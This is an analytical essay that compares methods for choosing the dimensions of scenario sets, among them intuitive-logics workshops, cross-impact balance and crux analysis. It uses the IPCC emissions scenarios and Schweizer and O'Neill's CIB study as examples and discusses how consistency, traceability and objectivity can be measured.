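# Comparing methods for choosing scenario dimensions, and what the comparisons say about AI scenarios built on expert cruxes

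## How are the dimensions of a scenario set chosen?

A scenario is a description of a possible future, often with an account of the events that lead to it. Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003), who examined about 70 scenario studies in *An updated scenario typology*, assumed that the word has no single correct definition. Companies, governments and scientists write scenarios when a decision depends on developments that nobody can predict well. They normally write several, which together make a scenario set. Scenario writers claim less than forecasters, who try to say what will happen. In the most common method, they present every scenario in the set as equally plausible and attach no probabilities, as Lloyd and Schweizer (2013) note in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*.

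Bishop, Hines and Collins complain in *The current state of scenario development* that practitioners use the field's vocabulary "every which way", so four words need defining. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a well-known set of greenhouse gas scenarios in 2000 as *Emissions Scenarios*. This set can illustrate the four words.

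- A **factor** is an uncertain feature of the future that a scenario may specify, such as the world's population in 2100. Other writers say descriptor, element, variable or driving force.
- A **state** is one of the alternative outcomes a factor can take. The IPCC's writers started from populations of 7, 10 and 15 billion.
- A **dimension** is a factor along which the scenarios in a set differ. Population was a dimension of the IPCC set. New climate policy was a factor but not a dimension, because every scenario assumed that there would be none.
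- An **axis** is one of the few dimensions, usually two, that organise the whole set. The IPCC's two were, roughly, how far the world's regions would integrate and whether societies would put economic growth or the environment first.

Writers have to choose dimensions because combinations multiply quickly. With *k* states each, *n* factors allow *k*ⁿ combinations. Five factors with three states give 3⁵ = 243, ten give 59,049, and twenty-one give more than ten billion. Nobody can plan against that many scenarios, and most exercises stop at two to seven. The IPCC's *Narrative Storylines and Scenario Quantifications* reports that the writing team invoked Occam's razor and wanted the fewest scenarios that would still make policymakers test their strategies against a significant range of futures.

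Scenario writers can reduce many uncertainties to a few dimensions in two ways. They can hold a minor factor constant across all the scenarios, as the IPCC did with climate policy, or they can tie it to an axis. For example, if they believe that a world of closed borders grows slowly, they can infer economic growth from the globalisation axis and don't need a separate axis for it. But if that link is weak, and slow growth could just as well occur with open borders, the set omits a future that somebody may need to plan for.

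### Three tasks

Building a scenario set involves three tasks. The first is to nominate factors by listing the things that might matter and the possible states of each. The second is to choose dimensions by selecting from that list the factors along which the scenarios will differ. The third is to combine states of different factors into scenarios by deciding which ones go together.

The literature divides the work at similar points, though rarely at exactly these. Ganz (2019), in *Key Factors for scenario generation for energy systems*, separates finding the descriptors of a system, working out how they affect one another, and drawing possible trend paths. The phases in IZT's *Scenario processes and studies*, a method description from a German futures institute, are defining the field, identifying and analysing key factors, generating scenarios and transferring them to their use. Neither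 scheme makes selection a separate step. Ganz goes straight from descriptors to their relations, and IZT includes selection in the analysis of key factors. This is unfortunate, because good work on the other tasks does not correct a mistake in one. For example, a factor that nobody nominates cannot become an axis, however careful the ranking, and people can write coherent stories on a poorly chosen pair of axes.

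### The intuitive-logics workshop

Most consultants and their clients use "scenario planning" to mean intuitive logics. Pierre Wack created the best-known form of this method at Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, and Peter Schwartz popularized it with his 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*. Bishop and colleagues, who sorted about two dozen scenario techniques into eight categories, consider it excellent but regret that most practitioners don't know of any other. In *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, Wright, Bradfield and Cairns describe it as a sequence of eight stages.

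The group first sets the agenda, which covers the issue of concern, the process, and how far ahead the scenarios should look. In the second stage, participants write driving forces on sticky notes, one per note, first alone and then together. A driving force is anything that could push the issue one way or another. Wright and colleagues show example notes on topics such as the take-up of social networking by older people, the cooperation of local officials, and how quickly IT systems become obsolete. The notes are numbered as high as 124.

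In the third stage, the group sorts the notes into clusters, tests the clusters in discussion and names them. One example cluster, "level of growth in inner city housing", contains eight notes, including the stability of interest rates, the zoning of land, the availability of cheap brownfield sites and confidence in the housing market. Each cluster then serves as a factor. Much of the reduction from many uncertainties to few therefore happens before any ranking, and another group could easily have clustered the notes differently. In the fourth stage, the group gives each cluster two states, which should be extreme but still highly plausible. For the housing cluster, these might be a building boom and a near standstill.

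The fifth stage is what people usually mean by choosing axes. Participants chart the clusters by their impact on the issue and their predictability. The two clusters that combine the greatest impact with the least predictability become factors A and B.

Uncertainty is harder to judge than it looks on the chart. The foresight guide of RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, treats it as several judgements, including how predictable a development is and how far experts agree about it. The guide also separates uncertainty about what will happen from disagreement about what is desirable, and says this ranking should cover only the first. Expert disagreement is therefore already part of the ordinary workshop procedure, though only as one part of a single rating.

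In the sixth stage the group crosses the two extremes of A with the two extremes of B to form a two-by-two matrix, in which each of the four cells is the outline of a scenario. Crossing works well only if the two factors are reasonably independent. RIVM gives the example of high economic growth, which may well come with high immigration. A group that used those two factors as its axes would find two cells easy to fill and the other two hard. RIVM therefore advises planners to check for such dependencies before they settle the structure of the set, for instance with a cross-impact analysis, in which experts judge how each driving force affects each of the others.

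The seventh stage adds broad descriptions to the four scenario skeletons. In the eighth stage, sub-groups write the stories, including the key events, their order and the reasons for them. The group can add any number of further factors to a storyline, but the states of those factors must fit the cell. Stages two to four belong to nomination, stage five to selection, and stages six to eight to combination.

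RIVM concedes that the recipe contains no practical rule for how to cluster the driving forces, how many critical uncertainties to take or how to combine them, and says that choosing the scenarios' underlying logic is very often the hardest step in a foresight study. Using two uncertainties is a convention, and Bishop and colleagues point out that the resulting two-by-two matrix is a special case of morphological analysis, an older technique in which the analyst lists any number of factors with any number of states and picks one state for each factor. They consider it "devilishly hard" to capture the uncertainties of the future in two dimensions. Some groups have gone further within the workshop format. The US National Park Service, for example, nested a second level of matrices inside the first and arrived at 16 climate scenarios. Lloyd and Schweizer, who mention the case, call such elaboration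 exceedingly rare.

Wright and colleagues have a different worry, about how participants nominate factors. Participants who reason forward from present causes tend to rely on familiar causal models and issues already in the news, so their scenarios are plausible but not very surprising. Wright and colleagues propose the backwards logic method, which starts from the organisation's objectives. The group imagines extreme success and extreme failure on each objective, asks what chain of causes could produce each outcome, and then tries to make the extremes more extreme. If the group cannot, its members should write down why. The factors then come from what would help or hurt the organisation most, and some of them might never have come up in ordinary brainstorming.

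### The IPCC emissions scenarios as an example

The IPCC set of 2000 has four families of scenarios, deliberately given the plain names A1, A2, B1 and B2. Each label stands for a whole family, whereas in the workshop notation of Wright and colleagues it stands for one end of an axis. The letter gives the family's position on one axis (A for economic orientation, B for environmental orientation), and the number gives its position on the other (1 for global integration, 2 for regional development). The table shows the writers' initial targets for population and output in 2100, with output in 1990 US dollars, and two of the qualitative states.

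| Family | Orientation | Population | World GDP | Energy use | Technological change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | global, economic | 7 billion | $550 trillion | high to very high | rapid |
| A2 | regional, economic | 15 billion | $250 trillion | high | slow |
| B1 | global, environmental | 7 billion | $350 trillion | low | medium |
| B2 | regional, environmental | 10 billion | $250 trillion | medium | medium |

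Lloyd and Schweizer describe how the writers reasoned from a cell to the states of the other factors. In A2 globalisation reverses, so the economy grows slowly, and slow growth goes with a large population. Because development stays conventional, A2 also keeps relying on cheap fossil fuels and uses a lot of energy and carbon per unit of output. In B1 globalisation brings growth, which leads to a smaller population, and sustainable development moves the world away from fossil fuels. The group discussed and judged how one factor affects another at each step.

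It is doubtful how far the IPCC's writing team chose the axes before it wrote the storylines. Lloyd and Schweizer present the set as a direct application of the intuitive-logics matrix, and a later IPCC summary, *A Short Description of the SRES Scenarios* (SRES is the special report of 2000), describes the four families as the result of combining the two choices. But according to the team's own account in the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios*, it spent most of 1997 formulating the storylines from the existing literature and its members' experience and creativity, then revised them over the next two years. There was "considerable resistance" within the team to classifying the storylines on two dimensions, and the diagram appears "for illustrative purposes only". The matrix may be partly a picture that the team drew afterwards, so the IPCC set is a better illustration of what two axes look like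 than of how a group picks them.

The IPCC team chose four scenarios because it wanted an even number, so that no scenario would look like the central or most likely one. It wanted more than two to show that the future depends on many dynamics, and no more than four to keep the process manageable. The team also decided to leave out surprises and disasters, which ruled out a scenario of economic collapse whichever axes the team chose.

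The two axes also only partly separated the outcomes that climate scientists cared about. Six modelling groups turned the four storylines into 40 quantified scenarios, and each family covered a sizable part of the range of emissions in the literature, so the families overlapped. The IPCC concluded that a given combination of the main driving forces does not determine an emissions path. The writers had to add another dimension within A1, the direction of energy technology, and split the family into fossil-intensive, non-fossil and balanced groups. That dimension may matter as much as either axis to somebody who wants to know about emissions.

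### Methods that do part of the work

In cross-impact balance (CIB), experts record how far each state of a factor promotes or restricts the states of the others, and an algorithm then finds the internally consistent combinations. Lloyd and Schweizer, who prefer CIB to intuitive logics for climate assessments, acknowledge that in both methods the scenario writers choose the factors and their states by judgement. CIB can therefore replace only the later stages of a workshop. It does affect the choice of dimensions indirectly, because its users need not fix two axes in advance and can see afterwards which factors vary across the consistent combinations.

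A Delphi surveys experts in several rounds, with anonymous answers and feedback between rounds. Depending on the questions, the panel can propose factors, rate their impact and uncertainty, or estimate how they will develop. Ganz assigns it to the last of these tasks. ISOE's *Scenarios and Forecasts* presents it as an alternative to a moderated stakeholder process for developing the scenarios themselves.

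In scenario discovery, analysts run a simulation model many times with different inputs and look for the conditions under which a policy fails. Those conditions become the dimensions of the scenario set. The method mainly selects dimensions, but it also does some combining, since a policy often fails only when several conditions occur together. The people who built the model nominated the candidate dimensions when they decided which inputs could vary.

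A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view on a larger question or narrow a disagreement about it. In a crux analysis, researchers collect cruxes from experts and rank them by how much learning the answers would change what people believe about the issue. The highest-ranked cruxes can then serve as axes. This method covers nominating and selecting dimensions, but not deciding which answers belong together in one scenario. Its ranking also differs from that of a workshop, where participants judge how strongly each factor would affect the issue itself.

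The methods are direct alternatives only where they perform the same task. A planner could combine them, for example by taking axes from a crux analysis and using CIB to fill in the scenarios, or by having a Delphi panel rate the driving forces that a workshop produced.

| Method | Nominates factors | Selects dimensions | Combines states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive logics | yes, by brainstorming and clustering | yes, by ranking impact and uncertainty | yes, by crossing two axes and discussing the rest |
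| Cross-impact balance | no | indirectly | yes, by calculation from recorded judgements |
| Delphi | can do | can do, by rating | seldom by itself |
| Scenario discovery | no, takes the model's inputs | yes, by searching model runs | in part |
| Crux analysis | yes, from experts' questions | yes, by ranking the questions | no |

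## What kinds of comparison have been made, and what can each show?

Researchers can compare scenario methods in four ways. They can assess the methods on paper against a list of criteria, re-analyse a finished scenario set with a second method, apply two methods to the same problem in parallel, or randomly assign people to methods.

### Four designs

In a conceptual assessment, an author sets out criteria and argues from a method's procedure how far it meets them. This works well for anything that follows from the procedure. For example, CIB users have to write down every judgement about how one factor affects another and workshop participants don't have to, so an author can conclude without an experiment that CIB leaves a fuller record. But a conceptual assessment can't show whether anyone reads the record or whether it improves the scenarios. The verdict also depends heavily on the criteria,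 since a method that does well on replicability may do badly on creativity.

In a re-analysis, researchers run the factors and states of a published scenario set through another method, as Schweizer and Kriegler did in 2012 when they applied CIB to the IPCC's emissions scenarios. Because the factors stay largely the same, a re-analysis can show how well the original team combined them, but it shows less about the choice of dimensions. Researchers also judge the old set by the new method's standard. A workshop scenario may fail a CIB test because it is incoherent, or because the analysts who filled in the matrix disagree with the workshop's participants about how the world works.

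Using two methods in parallel on the same problem gives researchers two scenario sets to compare, along with information about cost and what participants thought. But with one team per method, researchers can't tell differences between the methods from differences between the teams. If a single team uses both methods, it carries ideas from the first exercise into the second.

Random assignment deals with this problem if there are enough groups. Each group counts as one observation because its members influence one another, so 60 participants in groups of six provide only ten observations, or five per method if two methods are compared. Large experiments are expensive, so experimenters are tempted to use short sessions, simplified problems and outcomes they can measure the same day. They may then get reliable evidence of a method's immediate effects but learn very little about how it affects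 an organisation over several years.

### Why a difference is hard to credit to the dimensions

Even a randomised experiment can't isolate the effect of how dimensions are chosen if the methods also differ in several other ways. Researchers who compare a workshop with CIB typically change four features at once: how the dimensions are chosen, who supplies the judgements, how many factors the scenarios contain and the rule for combining states. If each feature has two options, the comparison tests only two of 16 possible combinations. Any difference in the results could come from one feature or from several together.

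A CIB study that Lloyd and Schweizer present as a success illustrates the problem. Schweizer and O'Neill (2013) built socioeconomic scenarios for climate research from 13 factors with three states each. One factor, the quality of governance, turned out to matter a great deal to how hard it would be for societies to adapt to climate change. Lloyd and Schweizer credit CIB with this discovery and think a workshop would probably have lost such marginal information. However, governance was in the study because experts had prioritised it in an online survey. The survey is not part of CIB, and a workshop organiser could give participants the same list. The IPCC's team of the 1990s had different members, fewer factors and two axes, so a comparison with its scenarios cannot show what a workshop would have done with governance on its list.

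To isolate the effect of how dimensions are chosen, researchers would have to give comparable groups the same list of factors and the same rule for filling in the scenarios, and vary only how the groups choose the dimensions. A test of crux-derived dimensions against workshop-chosen ones would need the same controls. If the crux analysts also consult different experts or start from a longer list of questions, researchers will learn little about the effect of using cruxes.

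### Turning the criteria into measures

Writers on scenario methods list many criteria for a good set of scenarios. Kosow and Gaßner (2008), in *Methoden der Zukunfts- und Szenarioanalyse*, include plausibility, consistency, comprehensibility, distinctness, transparency and effort. Anyone comparing methods has to decide how to measure such criteria, and the results depend on that decision.

Consistency can be measured in at least three ways. Workshop participants judge intuitively whether a story is coherent. Users of consistency analysis, a technique that compares states in pairs, judge whether two states can coexist. CIB users ask whether the states in a scenario promote one another. They add up the influences on each state and record the worst mismatch as an inconsistency score, which is zero for a fully consistent scenario. These tests can give different results. High average income and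 little schooling can exist in the same country, so the pair might pass a test of coexistence. But in Schweizer and O'Neill's matrix, little schooling counts against high income, and a scenario that combines the two with a small population clearly fails the CIB test.

Researchers can measure the diversity of a set of scenarios by how far apart the scenarios are, or by how much of the possible range they cover. Diversity may conflict with consistency, because analysts who apply a stricter consistency test discard more unusual combinations. Some researchers who study social transitions object to the consistency principle for this reason. They see inconsistencies as signs of coming change, and think that planners who remove them may remove the most interesting futures. Lloyd and Schweizer expect the opposite effect, because a computer that checks every combination can also find consistent futures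 that nobody had imagined. Researchers can determine which effect is larger only by counting actual scenarios.

Usefulness is the hardest to measure. An easy measure is to ask the participants. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, describe a study in which some groups debated opposing proposals or appointed a devil's advocate, while others sought consensus. Members of the adversarial groups rated their results more highly. But such ratings can mislead. Lloyd and Schweizer cite an experiment in which Seaver got the best probability estimates by averaging the answers of people who never met, but the experts had more faith in estimates from face-to-face discussion. A stricter measure is whether anybody acts on the scenarios. In a case that Wright and colleagues recount, senior people from several organisations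 agreed on a list of actions and accepted personal responsibility for them, but months later there was little or no sign that they had followed up.

### Traceability and consistency in two projects

Traceability means that a reader can follow how the writers arrived at their scenarios. To measure it, Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, asked whether the reader can find out four things: which future developments the writers considered, how they assumed these developments affect one another, why each scenario has the states it has, and why the set contains these scenarios rather than others. She also distinguished four levels of consistency: within one scenario, across the scenarios of a set, between the verbal and numerical versions of a scenario, and between the models that underlie those versions.

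Kosow applied the criteria to two projects that combined CIB with computer simulation. One, a demonstration for the German environment agency, built a common set of background assumptions for a group of environmental models of Germany in 2030. The other was a full application to Lima's water management up to 2040, with a simulator of the city's water system. She drew on 32 interviews across the two projects, project documents and her own observation as a participant. The ratings in the table are hers, on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 6.

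| Criterion | Germany 2030 | Lima 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability of assumed developments | 5 | 5 |
| Traceability of assumed links between them | 6 for method experts inside the project, 2 for outsiders and non-experts | 6 for method experts inside the project, 2 for outsiders and non-experts |
| Traceability of each scenario's make-up | 6 for method experts inside the project, 3 for outsiders and non-experts | 6 for method experts inside the project, 3 for outsiders and non-experts |
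| Traceability of the choice of scenarios | 3, for experts only | 1, for internal experts only |
| Consistency within each scenario | 6 | 5 |
| Consistency across the set | 6 | 4 |
| Consistency between verbal and numerical versions | does not apply | 4 |
| Consistency between the underlying models | no rating | 2 |

The high scores for consistency within scenarios and across the set are unsurprising, because Kosow used CIB's own criterion, and a team that applies the algorithm correctly will normally satisfy it. The exception was Lima, where the team gave up some consistency at the end of the project. It abandoned the CIB structure for one of its four scenarios to keep the support of the group that had helped build them.

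The traceability scores are better evidence, because they could have turned out either way. CIB did leave a record of how the factors affect one another, but people without expertise in the method could hardly follow it. The assumed links were hidden again once the team turned the results into storylines and model inputs. Most interviewees, including the modellers, cared little about either criterion, and Kosow leaves open how far the two contribute to practical usefulness. Her dissertation on the same projects, *The best of both worlds?* (Kosow 2016), also reports some unintended effects of CIB, including little room for creativity in the German project and a loss of power for the modellers and the scenario group in Lima.

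Neither project used intuitive logics, so we can't tell from Kosow's ratings whether CIB did better than a workshop would have. A workshop might have scored even lower with outsiders.

### Lloyd and Schweizer's argument for cross-impact balance

Lloyd, a philosopher of science, and Schweizer, a researcher on climate scenarios, make the most detailed argument covered here that CIB is better than intuitive logics. They begin with four faults of the workshop method.

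They object first that nobody can replicate a workshop, because participants leave most of their assumptions unstated. They also think the task is too complex, since participants may have to keep ten, fifteen or more interacting factors in mind at once. Their third objection, about sampling, bears most directly on the choice of axes. A workshop group simply assumes that the four futures from its two axes are different and comprehensive enough. Finally, they object that workshops are prone to bias, because individuals overrate what is familiar and underrate extremes, while groups defer to senior or vocal members and lose information that only one person has.

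Lloyd and Schweizer then ask which method is more objective, and distinguish seven meanings of the word:

- public, when other people can inspect the evidence and the reasoning;
- detached, when the investigators' wishes don't blind them to unwelcome evidence;
- unbiased, when errors don't lean in one direction (a father can badly want a dry day for his daughter's wedding and still judge the chance of rain without bias);
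- independently existing, like the climate system, which is there whatever we think of it;
- real, which covers more, since dreams are real but don't exist independently of us;
- procedural, when anyone who carries out the procedure gets the same result;
- structural, when a suitably diverse community has criticised a claim and responds to the criticism.

Lloyd and Schweizer conclude that CIB is more public, detached, unbiased and procedurally objective, because the matrix is open to inspection, experts judge only one pair of factors at a time, and a computer does the rest. They think CIB also does better on structural objectivity, because a critic can challenge and change a single entry without reconvening the whole panel. "Independently existing" and "real" describe the things scientists study, and Lloyd and Schweizer treat the objective methods as the way to learn about them.

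Some defenders of intuitive logics reply that objectivity is the wrong standard. They argue that the future depends on what people choose to do and that a scenario exercise should get them to act, so involvement may be better than detachment. Lloyd and Schweizer respond by pointing to how climate researchers use scenarios. To estimate a policy's effect, researchers compare it with a reference case that leaves the policy out, much as an experimenter uses a control group. If wishful thinking has shaped the reference case, the comparison is unreliable. This reply works only where scenarios serve as reference cases, so Lloyd and Schweizer limit their verdict to scientific assessments such as the IPCC's and explicitly exclude methods for business planning and military strategy.

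Even within those limits, the argument is weaker than its confident tone suggests. It is a conceptual assessment, and Schweizer co-wrote both of the CIB studies that serve as its main examples. The calculation is replicable, since the same matrix always gives the same scenarios, but a second panel could enter different numbers in the matrix. CIB also doesn't guarantee that experts make their judgments independently. Schweizer and O'Neill questioned their experts separately, but another team could have its experts fill in the matrix together, with the same senior people dominating the discussion. Kosow's low ratings from outsiders suggest that a public record can still be hard to use.

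Much of the evidence on bias comes from outside scenario work. In ten studies that Lloyd and Schweizer cite, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer to questions such as the population of a country. They should have been wrong 2% of the time, but were wrong in 5 to 50% of cases, with a median of 30%. A review of 136 studies found that formulas almost always predicted outcomes such as parole violations and psychiatric diagnoses at least as well as human judgement did. Those tasks have right answers and many past cases from which to derive a formula, which scenario writers lack. Long-term energy forecasts are closer to scenario work, and some were wrong by a factor of four. But the forecasters used complex simulations, and Lloyd and Schweizer concede that it is unclear how much of a part, if any, intuitive logics played. This evidence is a good reason to distrust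 a group's overall impression of a complicated future, but it doesn't show how much damage the biases do in a scenario workshop or whether CIB removes them.

### Assessments and defences of intuitive logics

Wright and colleagues reach a milder verdict with different criteria. They consider methods for "wicked problems", which are ill-defined and affect many people with conflicting values. They think such a method should have six attributes: a sound theoretical basis, structured analysis of complexity, participation by all stakeholders, a non-threatening setting in which to challenge people's views, an appropriate response to uncertainty, and agreed actions as its result, with named people responsible for them.

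Wright and colleagues judge that basic intuitive logics meets all six to some degree but arguably none fully. It is weakest on theory and on action. Groups often evaluate a strategy by giving it ticks or crosses under each scenario, without weighing one objective against another. The basic method also has no safeguard against differences in status, so junior participants may keep unpopular opinions to themselves. Lloyd and Schweizer make a similar complaint about groups. The two papers differ more on uncertainty. Lloyd and Schweizer criticise intuitive logics because its users refuse to say which scenarios are more likely, whereas Wright and colleagues think the method already deals with uncertainty well.

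Wright and colleagues then review additions that might repair the weaknesses, such as devil's advocates, anonymous Delphi rounds, role-play of absent stakeholders and formal scoring of strategies. They developed several of these additions themselves, so they have an interest in intuitive logics, much as Schweizer does in CIB. Their review also shows that workshops vary in design, so a result against the basic version may not hold for one with anonymous voting. Lloyd and Schweizer doubt that such additions help much, and cite tests in which any interaction between participants seemed to make them more overconfident. The disagreement is unresolved, partly because Wright and colleagues compare intuitive logics with other methods for structuring messy problems, but not with CIB.

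Wright and colleagues report that Derbyshire (2017) defends the lack of probabilities in intuitive logics by basing the method on the economist George Shackle's theory of potential surprise. Probabilities have to add up to one, so anyone who thinks of a new possible outcome must take some probability away from the others. Shackle used degrees of disbelief instead, which have no fixed total, so a planner can add a fifth future without changing her view of the first four. This is useful when nobody has a complete list of possible futures. If one accepts Shackle's axioms, this reasonably answers the complaint about missing probabilities. It doesn't help with the choice of axes, because a group can hold coherent degrees of disbelief about four futures and still have left out the most important one.

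Other defenders value gut feeling because it draws on tacit knowledge, which experienced managers may struggle to put into words or into the cells of a matrix. This is plausible for some problems. Wright and colleagues cite Herbert Simon's work on how experts recognise familiar elements in new situations, but also Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts can go wrong without noticing when their experience isn't relevant. Intuition should therefore be more reliable for a retailer thinking about shopping habits in five years than for a group writing scenarios for 2100.

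## Does cross-impact balance give more consistent scenarios than a workshop?

Cross-impact balance (CIB) gives more consistent scenarios than a workshop by its own definition of consistency. There is very little evidence on whether other people would also find its scenarios more coherent. Their judgments could differ from CIB's result because of how CIB calculates consistency.

### How CIB calculates consistency

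Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced cross-impact balance (CIB) in 2006. Analysts list the factors and the possible states of each, then ask experts the same question about every pair of states that belong to different factors. To paraphrase Lloyd and Schweizer's wording, if you knew only that factor X is in state x, would you take X's direct influence as a clue that factor Y is in state y, or as a clue that it isn't? The expert answers with a number from −3 (strongly restricting influence) to +3 (strongly promoting influence), where zero means no direct influence.

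The word "direct" prevents double counting. Suppose education slows population growth partly by making people richer. The expert should leave out this effect through income when judging how education affects population, because the judgements of how education affects income and how income affects population already cover it.

The answers make up the cross-impact matrix, which has separate entries for income's influence on education and education's influence on income. Weimer-Jehle's *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) recommends that the entries for a factor's alternative states balance out, so that an influence that promotes one state also restricts its opposites.

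To test a scenario *z*, the analyst looks at each factor *j* in turn and adds up the influences of all the other factors on each of its possible states *l*:

$$\theta_{j,l}(z) = \sum_{i \neq j} C_{i \to j}(z_i, l)$$

Here $z_i$ is the state of factor *i* in the scenario, and $C_{i \to j}(z_i, l)$ is the matrix entry for its influence on state *l* of factor *j*. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the state it contains has the highest sum of all that factor's states. Ties are allowed. The inconsistency score is the largest shortfall for any factor:

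$$\max_j \left( \max_l \theta_{j,l}(z) - \theta_{j,z_j}(z) \right)$$

Lloyd and Schweizer's example has three factors: world population, income per head, and education (the share of people with more than primary schooling). Each factor can be low, medium or high. They test a future with low population, high income and low education. The table uses made-up numbers on the experts' scale to show the arithmetic. Each cell lists the influences on the low, medium and high states, in that order.

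| | On population | On income | On education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low population | – | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0, +1 |
| High income | +2, 0, −2 | – | −3, +1, +2 |
| Low education | −3, +1, +2 | +2, 0, −2 | – |
| Sum | −1, +1, 0 | +1, 0, −1 | −4, +1, +3 |
| State in the scenario | low, −1 | high, −1 | low, −4 |
| State with the highest sum | medium, +1 | low, +1 | high, +3 |
| Shortfall | 2 | 2 | 7 |

All three factors fail, and the score is 7 because education has the largest shortfall. Changing education to high leaves its own sums the same, since they depend only on the other two factors, but education now passes because high is the state with the highest sum. If high education promotes high income and low population, those two factors pass as well and the score falls to zero. Lloyd and Schweizer also present this second combination as consistent.

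In their actual matrix, the worst-fitting factor has a sum of 13 for its best-supported state and −20 for the state in the scenario, so the score is 13 − (−20) = 33. On the experts' scale, two influences of at most 3 each would give sums between −6 and +6 and a score of at most 12, so the matrix entries must be on a larger scale. A score of 33 therefore means little except in comparison with other scores from the same matrix.

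Weimer-Jehle also describes succession, a way to repair an inconsistent scenario. The analyst moves each badly fitting factor to its best-supported state, recalculates the sums, and repeats until the scenario stops changing or starts to cycle. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026) uses a variant that changes only the factor with the largest shortfall at each step. In the made-up example, this means raising education, after which nothing else has to change.

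Few combinations pass the test. In Weimer-Jehle's illustration, which has five factors with three states each, only 2 of the 243 possible scenarios are consistent. A computer can check every combination if there are no more than about ten billion, but analysts have to sample from larger sets. Lloyd and Schweizer mention a German study of obesity that drew scenarios at random because its 43 factors, with two states each, gave almost nine trillion combinations.

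### The IPCC storylines

Schweizer and Kriegler (*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, 2012) used cross-impact balance to score the IPCC's four main storylines and found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency. They also ranked the other possible combinations of the same elements and concluded that the IPCC set under-represented one type of storyline with highly carbon-intensive development.

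The IPCC team included a fossil-intensive group among its A1 scenarios, but Schweizer and Kriegler argue that the set as a whole underrepresented one kind of carbon-heavy future. This is a practical problem because people who use the scenarios to prepare for severe climate change need good coverage of high emissions.

Some of the four storylines scored much better than others, which suggests that the matrix shares a fair amount of the IPCC team's view of the world. If it had contained a different view, all four would probably have scored badly. The weaker scores could still reflect a narrower disagreement about how one factor affects another.

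The two-by-two format may itself cause inconsistency. CIB users can leave a cell empty, but a workshop team has to write a story for every cell, even one whose two axis states fit together poorly. If this happened with the weaker IPCC storylines, the choice of axes was at fault, but if the team filled in the other factors badly, better axes would not have helped. We can't tell from an overall score which explanation is right, but we might be able to from the sums for the individual factors, which show where the mismatch is.

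### Schweizer and O'Neill's new climate scenarios

Schweizer and O'Neill used CIB to build new scenarios while climate researchers were preparing the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which describe how societies might develop without new climate policy. The designers of this framework had already fixed its two axes, so CIB had no part in choosing them. The axes were how hard it would be to reduce emissions (mitigation) and how hard it would be to cope with a changed climate (adaptation). The designers wanted five types of pathway, three in which both challenges would be low, medium or high together and two in which one challenge would dominate.

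The factors came from an online survey. Schweizer and O'Neill invited 74 experts, and 25 (34%) answered in time. Each expert could pick several factors that they thought mattered for mitigation or adaptation. Respondents picked income per head most often (84%), followed by extreme poverty (76%), population (68%) and quality of governance (52%). Schweizer and O'Neill dropped factors picked by fewer than a quarter of respondents, except education (24%), which they kept because participants at a scenario workshop in the same year had discussed it at length.

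This left 13 factors with three states each. Each factor can influence the 12 others, and each link needs nine judgements (three states by three states), so the matrix required 13 × 12 × 9 = 1,404 judgements. Schweizer and O'Neill obtained them from 19 experts, each of whom judged only the parts they knew about. Experts in a workshop made 108 judgements, enough to cover one factor's influence on the other 12, in an hour or less. At that rate, 13 hours of expert time would be enough to fill the matrix once. Lloyd and Schweizer compare this favourably with flying people to a workshop that lasts several days, although they admit that the analysts' own preparation makes CIB costly.

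A computer then scored all 1,594,323 (3¹³) combinations for inconsistency. The worst scored 93 or more. Schweizer and O'Neill kept the best 1,000, which scored from 0 to 9. Some of these scenarios therefore fail the strict test, and the analysts had to decide how much inconsistency to accept.

Because several experts had often judged the same part of the matrix, Schweizer and O'Neill could divide the judgements between two panels, A and B, and run the analysis twice. Comparing the two runs helps show how far the results depend on who fills in the matrix. Under both panels, consistent combinations occurred in all or most of the space, and the two challenges usually rose and fell together. With panel A's judgements, 850 of the 1,000 scenarios had the same level of challenge (low, medium or high) on both axes. The panels also agreed that poor governance goes with high challenges to adaptation,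 but they disagreed about innovation. Panel A's judgements, unlike panel B's, implied that a very innovative world could find it easy to reduce emissions and still be bad at adapting, with only medium progress on income, schooling and poverty.

The two axes were fixed in advance, but Schweizer and O'Neill revised which factors counted towards each. To place a scenario on the axes, they gave each factor's state one to three points for difficulty and combined the points into an index for each axis. The indices went through several versions. Survey respondents had considered income under both headings, but the final version counts it only towards adaptation. Agricultural productivity had appeared under mitigation and ended up in both indices. Urbanisation and the share of people living on coasts were dropped from both. Including coastal population had moved scenarios from the two types with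 easy adaptation to the type with high challenges on both axes, which Schweizer and O'Neill regarded as an artefact.

They documented these decisions and acknowledged that the choice of factors and weights can strongly affect a scenario's position. Part of the headline finding on governance follows from how the adaptation index was built. Governance is one of its seven equally weighted factors, so a badly governed world counts as harder to adapt in even before cross-impacts are considered. The experts also judged that poor governance worsens extreme poverty and education, which are in the same index. But this doesn't explain the whole finding. The other six factors had the same direct weight, and most factors in the index stayed at medium in the great majority of the best scenarios, whereas governance clearly separated the easy cases from the hard ones.

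The study shows that CIB can handle many more factors than a group could discuss in full. But it contains no workshop scenarios, so it can't show that CIB produces more consistent ones.

### The problem of circularity

A CIB score measures how well a scenario fits the matrix. The CIB analyst searches all the combinations and keeps those that fit best, whereas a workshop team writes its scenarios without seeing the matrix. The CIB set will therefore always score at least as well as the workshop's, and it will score better unless the workshop's scenarios also fit perfectly. This would be true even if the experts had filled in the matrix carelessly, so a higher score is not evidence that CIB scenarios are more coherent in any other sense.

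*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* uses "consistency" only for CIB's rule about the highest sum. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, call CIB consistency necessary but not sufficient for a coherent narrative, because a scenario can satisfy the rule and still contain states that are hard to justify together in a story.

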